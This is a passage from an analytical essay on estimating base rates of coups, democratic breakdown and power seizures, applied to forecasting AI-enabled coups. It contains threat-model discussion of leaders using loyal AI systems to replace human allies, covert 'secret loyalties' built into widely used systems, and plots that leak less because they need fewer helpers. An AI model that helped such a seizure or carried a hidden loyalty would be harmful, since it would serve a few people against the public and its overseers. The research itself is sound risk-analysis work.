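These figures all concern the same continent and the same length of time. Converted to rates for 54 African countries, they are 1.8 per cent per country-year in the Powell and Thyne record since 2000, 4.0 per cent in the Cline record since 1960, and 7.0 per cent in the Powell and Thyne record since 2020. The last figure is based on fewer than ten half-years, so it could reflect a lasting change or a few bad years in the Sahel. The forecaster settled on 48 per cent, close to the long-run average.

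In a post on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), another user working from the same record found 1.65 successful African coups a year from 1960 to 2023. That rate gives an 81 per cent chance of at least one coup in a year, which the user wrongly halved to get 40 per cent for six months. Large probabilities can't be halved or added in this way, and the correct six-month figure is 1 − exp(−0.825), or 56 per cent. In a discussion with johnnycaffeine (2024), the same user repeated the calculation from 2000 and got about 1.0 coup a year. When converted correctly, that rate gives 39 per cent for six months, which matches what efosong found by counting.

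### Breakdown in rich democracies

Coup lists miss many of the ways in which a democracy can end. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, studied all of them and concluded that the probability of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low. The details that follow come from the 2021 draft of the same study, *Is democracy in danger?*

Treisman used four sources to decide which countries were democracies in each year. One is Polity, where a country with a score of at least 6 counts as a democracy. The others are the campaign group Freedom House, the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, and the V-Dem project, whose experts rate many aspects of democracy. A breakdown is a year in which a country stops counting as a democracy. Treisman worked out how each of 195 breakdowns in the Polity and Freedom House data happened.

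In the Polity record, which goes back to the early 1800s, 44 per cent of democratic breakdowns were coups and 49 per cent were caused by elected incumbents who undermined democracy from inside. The rest were mostly invasions. In the Freedom House record, which starts in 1972, coups account for 23 per cent and incumbents for 76 per cent. Treisman attributes the shift to a sharp fall in coups, not to an unusually high rate of incumbent takeovers. A base rate that counts only military coups would miss most of the breakdowns in the Freedom House record.

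He then estimated survival models, which predict how long something lasts from its characteristics. They assume a Weibull hazard, which can rise or fall steadily with time. The unit is still the country-year, but the models include only years in which a country was already a democracy. The table shows the factor by which the hazard is multiplied when income is about 2.7 times higher (one unit of its natural logarithm) and when growth is one percentage point faster.

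| Definition of democracy | Country-years | Higher income | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 3,656 | × 0.54 | × 0.92 |
| V-Dem, all democracies | 3,229 | × 0.72 | × 0.94 |
| V-Dem, liberal democracies | 1,592 | × 0.65 (not significant) | × 0.83 |
| Freedom House, "free" | 1,855 | × 0.59 | × 0.92 |
| Lexical Index | 4,148 | × 0.60 | × 0.92 |

On the Polity figures, a democracy ten times as rich as another has about a quarter of its hazard, other things equal (our arithmetic). A long history of democracy also lowers the hazard in four of the five models. When Treisman added inequality, oil income and the state's administrative capacity, the effect of income was no longer statistically significant, because rich countries also have capable states (the correlation is 0.86). So we can't tell from these models whether wealth or a competent state protects democracy, though this matters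 little when forecasting for a country that has both.

Treisman estimated a hazard for the United States far below that of any democracy that has failed, though he grants that the future may not follow past patterns. In a talk summarized in Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, he called breakdown very unlikely in the United States but an erosion in the quality of its democracy quite plausible.

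Boese-Schlosser quotes Monty Marshall of the Polity project, who announced in February 2025 that it had cut the American score from +8 to 0. That counts as a breakdown under Treisman's own Polity threshold, though the estimated hazard for the United States was extremely low. The change is a reason to doubt either the model or its assumption that the future will resemble the past, unless Polity's coders overreacted, in which case there was no breakdown and the estimate stands. Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, calls the country by far the wealthiest ever to face a serious threat of this kind. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories of democratic stability would have pointed to the risk.

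The average democracy is much less secure than the American one looked. Boese-Schlosser counts 54 collapses of democratic regimes between 1999 and 2023. If there were about 90 democracies at any time in those years, the average rate of collapse was about 2.4 per cent per democracy per year. *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) finds democratic erosion in about two dozen countries in roughly the same period. Erosion need not end in collapse, and a coup can end a democracy that had not been eroding, so neither count can substitute for the other.

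### Years that depend on each other

Baker and colleagues treat every country-year as a separate game. Most statistical tests also assume that the rows of a table are independent, but country-years are not. A country that was poor and badly governed in 1975 was usually still both in 1976, and a coup can make the next one more or less likely.

Correlation between years of the same country can make a rate much less precise. A standard approximation from survey sampling divides the number of rows by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of years per country and ρ is the correlation between any two years of the same country. With 78 years and an invented correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 4.85, so the 10,764 country-years are about as informative as 2,219 independent ones. The 95 per cent interval around the 3.5 per cent success rate widens from 3.1–3.8 to 2.7–4.3 per cent. A higher correlation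 would widen it further.

Treisman clusters his standard errors by democratic episode, so that one unbroken spell of democracy counts as a single block of related observations. This makes his uncertainty estimates more realistic, but it doesn't account for shocks that hit many countries at once, such as the Great Depression or the end of the Cold War. Observations from different countries in the same region and decade may be as dependent on each other as observations from successive years in one country.

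The dependence can be useful when forecasting for a particular country. efosong worried that a recent coup might change the chance of another soon after, and so checked the calculation against the actual share of half-years with a coup. Someone forecasting for Niger or Mali would go further and use a higher rate than the African average.

### Country-years with almost no risk

The 457 coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset occurred in 94 states. If they had been spread at random over 167 states of equal age, only about 11 states would have had none (our arithmetic), but 73 had none. Some of the 73 were young countries with few years in the record, but that can't explain so wide a gap. The annual risk is substantial in some countries and close to zero in others.

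Counting the peaceful years of countries where a coup was not possible makes coups look rarer than they are in the places where they can occur. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz addressed a general version of this problem in 2004 with what they called the possibility principle. To learn why something happens, they argued, researchers should compare the cases where it happened with cases where it could have happened but didn't. A case belongs in the comparison if at least one accepted cause of the outcome is present, unless some other factor is known to rule the outcome out.

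Treisman counts only the years in which a country was a democracy, since only a democracy can suffer a democratic breakdown. A coup panel should exclude colonial years for a similar reason.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody can say in advance which countries are safe. One shortcut is to keep only the states that have had at least one attempt. In Powell and Thyne's data, this leaves 94 states and 5,734 country-years, and raises the success rate per country-year from 2.2 per cent for 167 countries to 4.0 per cent. But this selects countries by the outcome. It leaves out those that were at risk but happened to have no attempts, so the rate is too high. The 138-country panel may have the same fault.

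Split-population models avoid choosing. They assume that a fraction *s* of countries is at risk, with a hazard *p* each year, and that the rest are not at risk at all. The chance that a country goes *n* years without a coup is then

(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *p*)^*n*

The statistician estimates *s* and *p* together from the data. Suppose that half of all countries are at risk, with a hazard of 5 per cent a year. The average hazard across all countries is 2.5 per cent at the start. After 60 quiet years, a country has a 4.4 per cent chance of being at risk, and its hazard for the next year is 0.22 per cent. Applying the starting average to this country would give a forecast about eleven times too high.

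The weakness of these models is that they assume safe countries stay safe. Observers once considered Chile and Uruguay stable democracies, but both had military coups in 1973. It is also hard to tell from the data whether a country has no risk or a very small one, because in both cases there are usually no recorded seizures. That difference could matter a great deal for a rare but catastrophic event.

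### Countries of unequal size

Counting by country-year gives Luxembourg the same weight as India, and so do Treisman's figures for the share of countries that are democracies. On the V-Dem measure, that share fell modestly, from 56 per cent in 2010 to 52 per cent in 2020. V-Dem's population-weighted averages have fallen further, partly because of India. If a country with 1.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people stops being a democracy, the share of countries that are democracies falls by about half a percentage point, while the share of people living in democracies falls by about 17 points.

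The population-weighted figure is better for describing how many people live under autocrats, but it is a poor guide to the chance of a seizure. A country with a hundred times as many people still has only one government to take over, so there is no reason to expect a hundred times as many coups.

When every country-year counts equally, the United States, China and Russia together make up about 2 per cent of a panel of 138 countries. The average rate therefore mostly reflects small, poor states and is a weak guide to the powers most likely to have advanced AI first. Weighting those three more heavily would not help much, because there are only a few hundred country-years of data on them.

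### When a group has no events

Many groups of countries that matter to a forecast have had no seizures. The previous section covered ways to estimate a rate from a count of zero, while the rule of three gives an upper limit. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest rate *p* that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of seeing nothing is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 when *np* is close to 3. For the three invented democracies, with 60 country-years and no military coup, the limit is 5 per cent a year, higher than any of the success rates in the table of real countries.

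A larger group gives a lower limit. If 30 rich democracies had gone 60 years without a successful coup, that would make 1,800 country-years, and the limit would be 0.17 per cent a year, or about 1.7 per cent for one country over ten years. The limit on the chance of at least one coup among all 30 would still be 39 per cent over ten years. If years of the same country are correlated at 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, the 1,800 country-years carry only as much information as about 460 independent ones, and the limit for a single country rises to 0.66 per cent a year.

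Skeptonomics' blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* reports that new democracies had about a 25 per cent chance of becoming dictatorships within ten years, while every democracy that reached the age of 50 was still one ten years later. Even so, the 95 per cent interval for the risk to 50-year-old democracies ran up to 14 per cent, roughly what the rule of three gives for 21 cases. The post's method estimates the risk at each age separately. Pooling neighbouring ages would give a tighter limit, but the same few countries would supply most of the extra years.

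The limit is only an upper bound on the rate. A true rate of one in a million would also produce an empty record, and the rule can't distinguish it from a rate just under 3/*n*. The rule also assumes that the group was chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes. Kaufman recalls that Przeworski and colleagues found in 1997 that no democracy had ever failed with an income above $6,055 a head, in 1975 dollars. That was Argentina's income before its 1976 coup. Because the threshold is the income of the richest democracy on record to fail, the group above it has no failures by construction, and applying the rule of three to that group would overstate its safety. A threshold fixed in advance, or a test on the years after 1997, would be fairer.

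Finally, whether a count is zero depends on which list of coups the analyst uses. A later version of the Cline Center (2020) data codes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and a self-coup. The attack falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition because nobody was trying to remove the sitting president. An analyst counting attempted seizures in old, rich democracies would therefore find at least one event in the first list and could find none in the second.

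## Counting by leaders, ruling coalitions and would-be seizers

The chance of a coup depends partly on who is in power, who helps them stay there and who wants to replace them. A table of country-years leaves out most of this, so some researchers count leaders or the groups around them. For AI-enabled coups, it may be most natural to count the few people in a position to attempt one.

### Leader-months

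CoupCast, a forecasting project that Curtis Bell began at the non-profit One Earth Future, estimated every national leader's risk of being overthrown by a coup in each month. Its unit is the leader-month, or one leader in office for one month. CoupCast's underlying data set, REIGN, held more than 130,000 leader-months by April 2019, according to One Earth Future (2021).

*Predicting Regime Change* describes forecasts based on factors including economic conditions, infant mortality, the election calendar, the age of the regime, and the leader's age and military background. The team trained regression models on the years 1950 to 1974 and used them to predict coups in 1975. They added those predictions to the data, retrained the models to predict 1976, and repeated this process up to the present. They combined the results with those of a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision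 trees. The system predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021, but its training data contained only about 600 coups.

Those totals imply a rate of about 0.46 per cent per leader-month, or 5.4 per cent a year. This is our calculation, and it is rough because the two totals come from different descriptions of the data. Powell and Thyne's list gave the same 5.4 per cent for attempts per country-year. The exact match is partly luck, but the two rates should be close because a country normally has one leader at a time. Twelve leader-months therefore make one country-year, and changing the unit leaves the annual rate about the same, as it does between years and months.

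The leader-month is useful when the risk changes during a leader's time in office. Suppose that leaders face an 8 per cent chance of a coup in each of their first two years and 2 per cent in every later year (invented figures). A country that changes its leader every two years always faces the higher risk, so its chance of a coup over ten years is 56.6 per cent. If a new leader stays for all ten years, the chance is 28.0 per cent. If the leader has already served at least two years, it is 18.3 per cent. A plain country-year rate would give all these countries the same forecast.

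One Earth Future's executive director came to doubt that the predictions could affect policy much, and the organisation gave CoupCast to the University of Central Florida in 2021. Jonathan Powell, co-author of the Powell and Thyne list, now directs it and planned a relaunch for spring 2025.

### How dictators lose power

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted dictators by how they fell. He found 316 who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a category that excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 whose fall he could establish the cause of, regime insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16.

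Svolik counts every forced removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his coups include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Coups are still the largest category when he excludes dictators who served less than a year.

The 68 per cent figure describes who removes dictators when somebody does, not how likely a dictator is to fall in a given year. Here are three versions of an invented record, each covering 1,000 years of rule by various dictators.

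| Version | Fell to insiders | Fell in other ways | Insiders' share | Insider hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 16 | 68% | 3.4% |
| No uprisings, assassinations or invasions | 34 | 0 | 100% | 3.4% |
| Half as many falls of every kind | 17 | 8 | 68% | 1.7% |

In the second version the insiders' share rises to 100 per cent, although insiders are no more dangerous than before. In the third, insiders are half as dangerous, but their share hasn't changed.

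To turn the share into an annual rate, we need to know what fraction of dictators lost power by force and how long dictators served on average. About two thirds of the dictators in the same data left office by non-constitutional means, so about 45 per cent of all dictators fell to insiders. If we assume that dictators served for seven years on average, the rate is about 6.4 per cent per year in office. If they served for ten, it is 4.5 per cent. We can't use the median, which is about three and a half years, because a few dictators ruled for nearly half a century and account for many of the leader-years.

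Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, notes that Archigos, a data set of national leaders, has only about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them by coup. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) counted regimes instead and found that coups ended 35 per cent of the authoritarian regimes that have collapsed since 1945. Many coups replace the dictator but leave the same party or officers in charge, so it makes sense that coups account for a smaller share of regime collapses than of irregular leader exits.

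All of these figures describe dictatorships, where a coup usually replaces one unelected ruler with another. They are weak evidence of how often someone takes over a democracy.

### Ruling coalitions

Dictators are vulnerable to insiders because they can't rule alone. Svolik defines a ruling coalition as the people who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, his coalition consisted of his father's old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party.

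Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models how a dictator and these allies share power. No court or other independent authority can enforce a bargain between them, and either side can resort to violence. The dictator can use his position to take more power than they agreed he should have, and the allies' only effective threat is to remove him. But they can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, so they may tolerate a power grab. Each one they tolerate strengthens the dictator and makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed.

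The model predicts two kinds of dictatorship. In a contested one, the allies can still threaten the ruler and so keep him partly in check. In an established one, he has taken so much power that their threat is no longer credible. Svolik expects few dictators to get that far, but he thinks this accumulation of power explains why rulers such as Stalin and Castro lasted so long. An established dictator's inner circle seldom removes him. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

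A coup list can miss the dictators who seize the most power. Suppose that a dictator needs three successful power grabs to become established, and that his allies have a 60 per cent chance of removing him at the first, 40 per cent at the second and 20 per cent at the third (invented figures). Of 100 dictators who try, 60 fall at the first grab, 16 at the second and about 5 at the third. A coup list would record those 81 removals. The other 19 dictators would gain nearly complete power, but the list would show only years without a coup in their countries. Calculating a rate per country-year from this list would therefore count the years after the most thorough seizures as evidence of safety.

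Forethought argues that a ruler with advanced AI could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems. In Svolik's model, such a ruler would become established at once, and his country's record would look peaceful from then on.

Formal institutions can make a power grab harder. A politburo or ruling council that meets regularly under fixed rules helps the dictator's allies learn what he is doing, and any breach of the rules is a sign to them that he is trying to take more power. Svolik's examples include China's Politburo Standing Committee and the Chilean junta under Pinochet.

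The rate of coups depends heavily on the kind of coalition. In Zhu's data, military regimes account for 5.6 per cent of country-years but more than 22 per cent of coup attempts. Dominant-party regimes, such as Mexico's before 2000, account for 22.6 per cent of country-years and 16.7 per cent of attempts. A military regime thus faced about five times as many attempts per year as a dominant-party one (our arithmetic). Zhu argues that this is because the members of a junta share power without trusting one another, while a ruling party has common goals and rules for choosing the next leader.

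A larger coalition isn't necessarily better at restraining its leader. When any one of several allies could stop a power grab, each would rather someone else took the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose resisting would harm an ally half as much as the power grab would. If all the allies follow the same strategy, each resists with a probability that makes resisting and waiting equally attractive. The chance that nobody resists is then 25 per cent with two allies and 46 per cent with ten.

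Some researchers count the groups inside and outside the ruling coalition, as Philip Roessler's *The Enemy Within* (2011) does for ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa. A group with ministers and officers in the central government is well placed to stage a coup, while a group outside it has to fight its way in. Roessler argues that rulers pushed rival groups out of government to protect themselves from coups, and accepted a higher risk of civil war.

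Counting coups per country-year would hide that exchange of coup risk for civil war risk. Suppose each of three groups in a government has a 2 per cent annual chance of staging a coup, and an excluded group has a 2 per cent annual chance of starting a civil war. If the ruler expels one group, the annual chance of a coup falls from 5.9 to 4.0 per cent, but the chance of either a coup or a civil war stays at 5.9 per cent.

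Expelling one group doesn't protect a ruler from the people who remain. Uganda's first government after independence included many ethnic groups, until Prime Minister Milton Obote broke up that coalition in 1966. Five years later he tried to remove Idi Amin from military command, and Amin overthrew him.

Sharing power can also make a regime more stable. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels usually last a long time because their leaders had to give real authority to military commanders to win the war. After years of fighting together, the leader and the commanders can trust one another's promises.

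### Why about half of coup attempts succeed

A would-be seizer is someone who would take power illegitimately if they had a good enough chance. Coup lists include only the people who tried. Zhu counts 491 attempts since 1950 in Powell and Thyne's updated list, of which 245 succeeded. Other lists give different success rates, mostly because they define an attempt differently.

| Record | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
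|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, as counted by Zhu | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |
| Baker and colleagues, without conspiracies | 641 | 376 | 59% |
| Baker and colleagues, with conspiracies | 839 | 376 | 45% |

Including conspiracies lowers the success rate because none of them succeeded. This is almost certainly true by definition, since a conspiracy that succeeds is recorded as a coup. Baker and colleagues probably get higher rates than the Cline Center because they count a country-year with one failure and one success as a single success.

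An average of about a half also hides large differences between countries. In Zhu's table, all 13 attempts in Venezuela failed. If each had had an even chance of success, all 13 would fail about once in 8,000 times. In Haiti, 9 of 13 succeeded. For 2017, Ward and Beger put an attempt's chance of success at about 40 per cent in Turkey and one in three in Russia. Success also varies with popular support. Of the 82 coups that Baker and colleagues class as popular, 71 succeeded (87 per cent), compared with 55 per cent of the coups that were neither popular nor mere conspiracies.

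It would be a mistake to take any of these rates as the chance that a new kind of actor would succeed. Plotters choose when to act, and those who fail may face prison, exile or death. Zhu describes their decision with a simple inequality. If success is worth *B*, failure costs *C* and the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

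Zhu treats *B* and *C* as roughly equal, so plotters should wait until they have at least an even chance. He takes the success rate of 49.9 per cent as some support for this. But if every plotter waited for at least an even chance and judged it correctly, the average success rate would be well above 50 per cent. So many plotters must either overestimate their chances or act at worse odds.

Zhu suggests that some plotters act at worse odds to save themselves, as Amin did. If doing nothing would also leave a plotter worse off by *D*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *D*)/(*B* + *C*). When *B* and *C* are equal and *D* is half as large, a 25 per cent chance of success is enough. A head of state or company chief who feared that a rival was about to seize power might reason the same way.

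The recorded success rate can mislead when only people with good odds act. In an invented population of 100 would-be seizers, ninety have a 5 per cent chance of success, ten have a 60 per cent chance, and nobody acts without at least an even chance. Only the ten act, and about six succeed. The recorded success rate is therefore about 60 per cent, but the average chance across all 100 is 10.5 per cent. Applying the recorded rate to a person picked at random from the 100 would overestimate that person's chance nearly sixfold.

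Suppose that a new technology raises the other ninety's chance of success from 5 to 55 per cent. All 100 act, and about 56 succeed. The recorded success rate falls from 60 to 55.5 per cent, while the number of seizures rises about ninefold. Most of the new danger comes from people who would not have tried before.

The historical record fits this. In Zhu's data, about half of attempts succeed under every type of regime, although the number of attempts per year varies several-fold between types. Baker and colleagues find that attempts have become less frequent, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. When conditions change, the number of attempts seems to change much more than the success rate.

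### Plots that leave no record

We could correct for this selection if we knew about abandoned plots, but most leave no trace. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) counts plots that government officials reported or alleged, and officials can report only the plots they discover. Peyton and colleagues require at least two sources for each event in the Cline Center's data. A colonel who considered a coup, sounded out two friends and gave up would appear in neither list.

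No one knows how many people would seize power if they could. Zhu's total of 491 attempts averages about 6.6 a year worldwide. That could mean 66 would-be seizers who each have a 10 per cent chance of trying in any year, or 6,600 who each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The record fits both equally well, because it shows only the number of people multiplied by the chance that each one tries. But in a forecast about five newly powerful people, the chance that at least one of them tries in a given year is 41 per cent in the first case and 0.5 per cent in the second.

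### Actors, attempts and successes

A forecast based on would-be seizers needs three inputs. These are the number of actors *n*, the chance *a* that each one tries during the forecast period, and the chance *s* that an attempt succeeds. If the actors behave independently, the chance of at least one successful seizure is

P = 1 − (1 − *as*)^*n*

Suppose each actor has a 2 per cent chance of trying to seize power and a 45 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries. Each actor then has a 0.9 per cent chance of seizing power, so the chance of at least one seizure is 4.4 per cent with 5 actors and 16.5 per cent with 20. These figures are only an illustration, because the 2 per cent is a guess and the 45 per cent is in the range of past success rates, which may not apply to new actors.

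While the total is small, doubling any input roughly doubles it. The success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so raising it can multiply the total by at most 2.2. The attempt rate could rise much further. If it were 20 per cent instead of 2, with the success rate still at 45 per cent, the total for five actors would be 37.6 per cent. To reach a total of 10 per cent, Davidson's estimate for AI-enabled coups, five actors would each need a 4.6 per cent chance of trying, while twenty would each need 1.2 per cent.

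The formula also treats each actor's decision as independent of the others'. If most potential seizers are opportunists, the same opportunity may tempt them all at once, and the number of actors then matters less. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that seizing power looks easy, that each actor then has a 20 per cent chance of trying, and that nobody tries otherwise. Each actor's overall chance of trying is still 2 per cent. The total falls only from 4.4 to 3.8 per cent with five actors, but from 16.5 to 8.5 per cent with twenty.

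### Whom to count when a few people control frontier AI

A narrow count for AI-enabled coups might include the chief executives of the leading AI projects and the heads of state of the countries where those projects are based. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult benchmark for AI models. Their chief executives and the presidents of the United States and China make five people. A broader count would add generals, senior officials and other executives with access to the strongest systems, and could easily reach twenty. On our illustrative figures, counting twenty people instead of five raises the forecast from 4.4 to 16.5 per cent.

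People are counted because they might be able to seize power, whether or not they want to, so the attempt rate has to account for those who would never try. The rate should fall as the list gets longer, because the people added have less power and so usually have a worse chance of success and less reason to try. Applying the rate that seems right for five people to twenty would exaggerate the total.

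An actor can also be a group. If an executive could seize power only with a general's help, the two count as one actor. The ruling coalition is the better unit here, because the chance of an attempt depends on whether the whole group agrees.

The count could change quickly. Forethought expects rising costs and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading projects. Once AI can do the research itself, a few leaders within a project might be the only people with access to the best systems. But a senior employee or a foreign government might build a secret loyalty into a widely used system, and a list of office-holders would not include them.

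Having fewer actors doesn't necessarily lower the risk of a seizure, because rivals can stop one another. Suppose again that each actor has a 2 per cent chance of trying. With one actor, no rivals and a 90 per cent success rate, the total risk is 1.8 per cent. With five actors and a 45 per cent success rate, it is 4.4 per cent. With twenty actors who watch one another so closely that only 5 per cent of attempts succeed, it is 2.0 per cent.

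Forethought's view that a single dominant project is more dangerous holds in this model only if rivals lower each project's attempt rate or success rate enough to outweigh the extra projects. With five projects instead of one and the same attempt rate for each, the success rate would have to fall from 90 per cent to below 18 per cent. Close rivals might well lower it that much, but no past case shows whether they would.

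### What changes when a plotter needs fewer helpers

If AI replaced a plotter's human helpers, all three inputs could rise, and the historical data can't tell us by how much.

The number of actors would rise because some people who could never have recruited an army, such as company executives, might no longer need one. Zhu lists the obstacles that plotters have faced: they can't recruit openly, they don't know how other factions will react, and any co-conspirator may decide it is safer to betray them to the ruler. A group that controls loyal machines would avoid some of these problems.

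The attempt rate would rise because plots with fewer helpers are less likely to leak. Suppose that each helper has a 3 per cent chance of exposing a plot before the attempt. About 40 per cent of plots with 30 helpers would then stay secret, compared with about 91 per cent of plots with 3. If half of the secret plots succeed, 100 plots would lead to about 20 successful coups with 30 helpers per plot and about 46 with 3.

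Powell and Thyne's list, which leaves out conspiracies, would record this change as more than twice as many attempts with the same 50 per cent success rate. A list that included every exposed plot would still show 100 events, but the success rate would rise from 20 to 46 per cent. Both lists would show the same number of seizures. A forecaster who takes the attempt rate from one list and the success rate from the other will count the leaks twice or not at all.

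AI might also reduce what would-be seizers lose when they fail. An executive who secretly tries to make AI systems loyal to him, and finds that it hasn't worked, may be able to stop without anyone noticing. If the loss from failure is only a ninth of the gain from success, Zhu's inequality implies that an attempt is worthwhile to him when its chance of success is above 10 per cent. People would then attempt seizures that were likely to fail, and the recorded success rate could fall while the danger grew.

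The effect on the success rate is harder to predict, because a coup that many people must join works differently from one that a single person controls. In the simplest version of Baker and colleagues' model, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants needed to overthrow the regime is no more than *b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the benefit of success divided by the cost of failure. This limit is 50 per cent when the benefit equals the cost. It rises to 80 per cent when the benefit is four times the cost, because people join at worse odds and their joining improves the odds for everyone else. A larger prize can therefore make a coup with many participants more likely to succeed, whereas it only persuades a lone plotter to accept a worse chance.

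### Leaders who try to stay in office

The best evidence about people who already have an opportunity may come from leaders who refuse to give up power. Zhu counted 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024 at what he calls autocoups, in which a leader tries to stay in office after the rules require a handover. Of these, 87 (79 per cent) succeeded, a much higher rate than for coups against a leader. Zhu adds that leaders who fail usually face milder consequences than failed coup plotters, and that those who succeed stay in power longer than leaders who came in through a coup.

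By Zhu's inequality, leaders who face milder consequences should be willing to try at worse odds, which would lower the success rate. The rate is high anyway, probably because incumbents start with large advantages. They can recruit supporters openly, and they already command the army and the civil service. Some failures may also be missing from the list, since a president who floats a third term and then drops it may not count as having tried.

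These cases could give an attempt rate per opportunity, which ordinary coup data can't provide. Every leader who reaches the end of a fixed term has a chance to stay on illegally, so a researcher could count these leaders and divide the 110 attempts by the total. The rate would be based on politicians whose subordinates could still refuse to cooperate, so it would be at best a starting point for estimates about a company executive or a head of state who no longer needed subordinates' cooperation.

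## Counting by technological transitions and capability jumps

Like the end of a leader's fixed term, new technology can create a chance to seize power, because it can give a few people weapons, wealth or information that their rivals lack. Forecasters who see this as the main danger from AI can calculate the share of past technological transitions in which a small group took over a state or came to dominate other countries. Each transition counts once, whether it lasts four years or a century, so the rate doesn't depend on how long the AI transition will take.

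We know of no published count of this kind for seizures of power, although researchers have made similar counts for extinction and for war. An analyst has to choose a list of transitions and then decide which of them led to a seizure.

### Choosing the list and the events

There may have been as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, according to The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*, which traces two of them to the Hundred Years' War. The Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* describes a stricter definition, which the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray set out in 2001. They reserve the term "military revolution" for changes that remake states and societies as well as armies, and call smaller changes within the armed forces "revolutions in military affairs". By their definition, there have been only about five military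 revolutions.

Economists have longer lists of general-purpose technologies, which can change a whole economy. The lists run from bronze, iron and the domestication of plants and animals to electricity, the computer and the internet, and can reach twenty entries. Some already include AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology. The effects of those three are far from over, so it is too early to count them as transitions that passed without a seizure.

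The base rate depends as much on how we define a seizure as on how many transitions we list. Under a narrow definition, a seizure occurs only when a small group uses a new technology to take over its own country. We know of no clear case, though cannon arguably helped fifteenth-century kings subdue their nobles.

A broader definition includes the conquest of other countries. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, who had horses, guns and steel weapons. An Inca civil war, smallpox and local allies helped him. The East India Company, a private firm, took control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757, having conspired with one of the enemy's commanders. Industrial weapons and steamships later helped European states conquer much of Africa and Asia. The broadest definition would include any country that gained a large military lead. New technology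 often produces such a lead, if Hundley is right in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* that revolutions driven by technology give an advantage to the first nation to use them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with such a weapon until the Soviet Union exploded its own in August 1949. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, according to Grace (2020). AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden technological advances, estimates that the bomb amounted to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

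Very few people controlled the atomic bomb at first. The project was so secret that officials fully briefed Harry Truman only after he became president in April 1945. Yet nobody used the bomb to take over the American government. Congress put the programme under a civilian commission in 1946, and Truman had to win an election in 1948 to stay in office. On the narrow definition, the American nuclear monopoly counts as a transition without a seizure.

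It is harder to say whether the United States dominated other countries. It occupied Japan, but it had nearly won that war before it dropped the bomb. Its nuclear monopoly didn't prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that began in June. An analyst who judges by results would not count this as domination, but one who judges by opportunity might, on the grounds that the United States could have issued threats that Moscow had no means of answering.

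It is unclear how good that opportunity was. The United States had few bombs in the early years, and the project to build the first ones cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence was weak. The huge leap in explosive power per kilogram may therefore have brought a much smaller leap in the ability to coerce a large country.

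If American leaders could have dominated the world but chose not to, other leaders with a similar lead in AI might choose differently. If American leaders never had a realistic chance, the monopoly does not belong in the denominator under Mahoney and Goertz's possibility principle.

One case is also very little evidence. By the 5 per cent standard behind the rule of three, a single trial without a seizure rules out only a chance of seizure above 95 per cent. Splitting the monopoly into four one-year trials doesn't change that limit for the whole period.

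The table shows the rate of seizure for each combination of transition list and seizure definition. We add half an imaginary seizure and half an imaginary non-seizure to the record, so *k* seizures in *n* transitions give a rate of (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). The columns use illustrative definitions. The first counts only takeovers of a group's own country, the second adds the two waves of European conquest, and the third also adds the nuclear monopoly.

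| Transitions on the list | No seizures | Two seizures | Three seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 22.7% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 11.9% | 16.7% |

Lengthening the list from five entries to twenty divides the rate by 3.5, while broadening the definition of seizure multiplies it by seven. Counting the nuclear monopoly, a doubtful case, raises the rate by 40 per cent if the analyst has already counted the conquests, but would triple it if the monopoly were the only seizure on the list.

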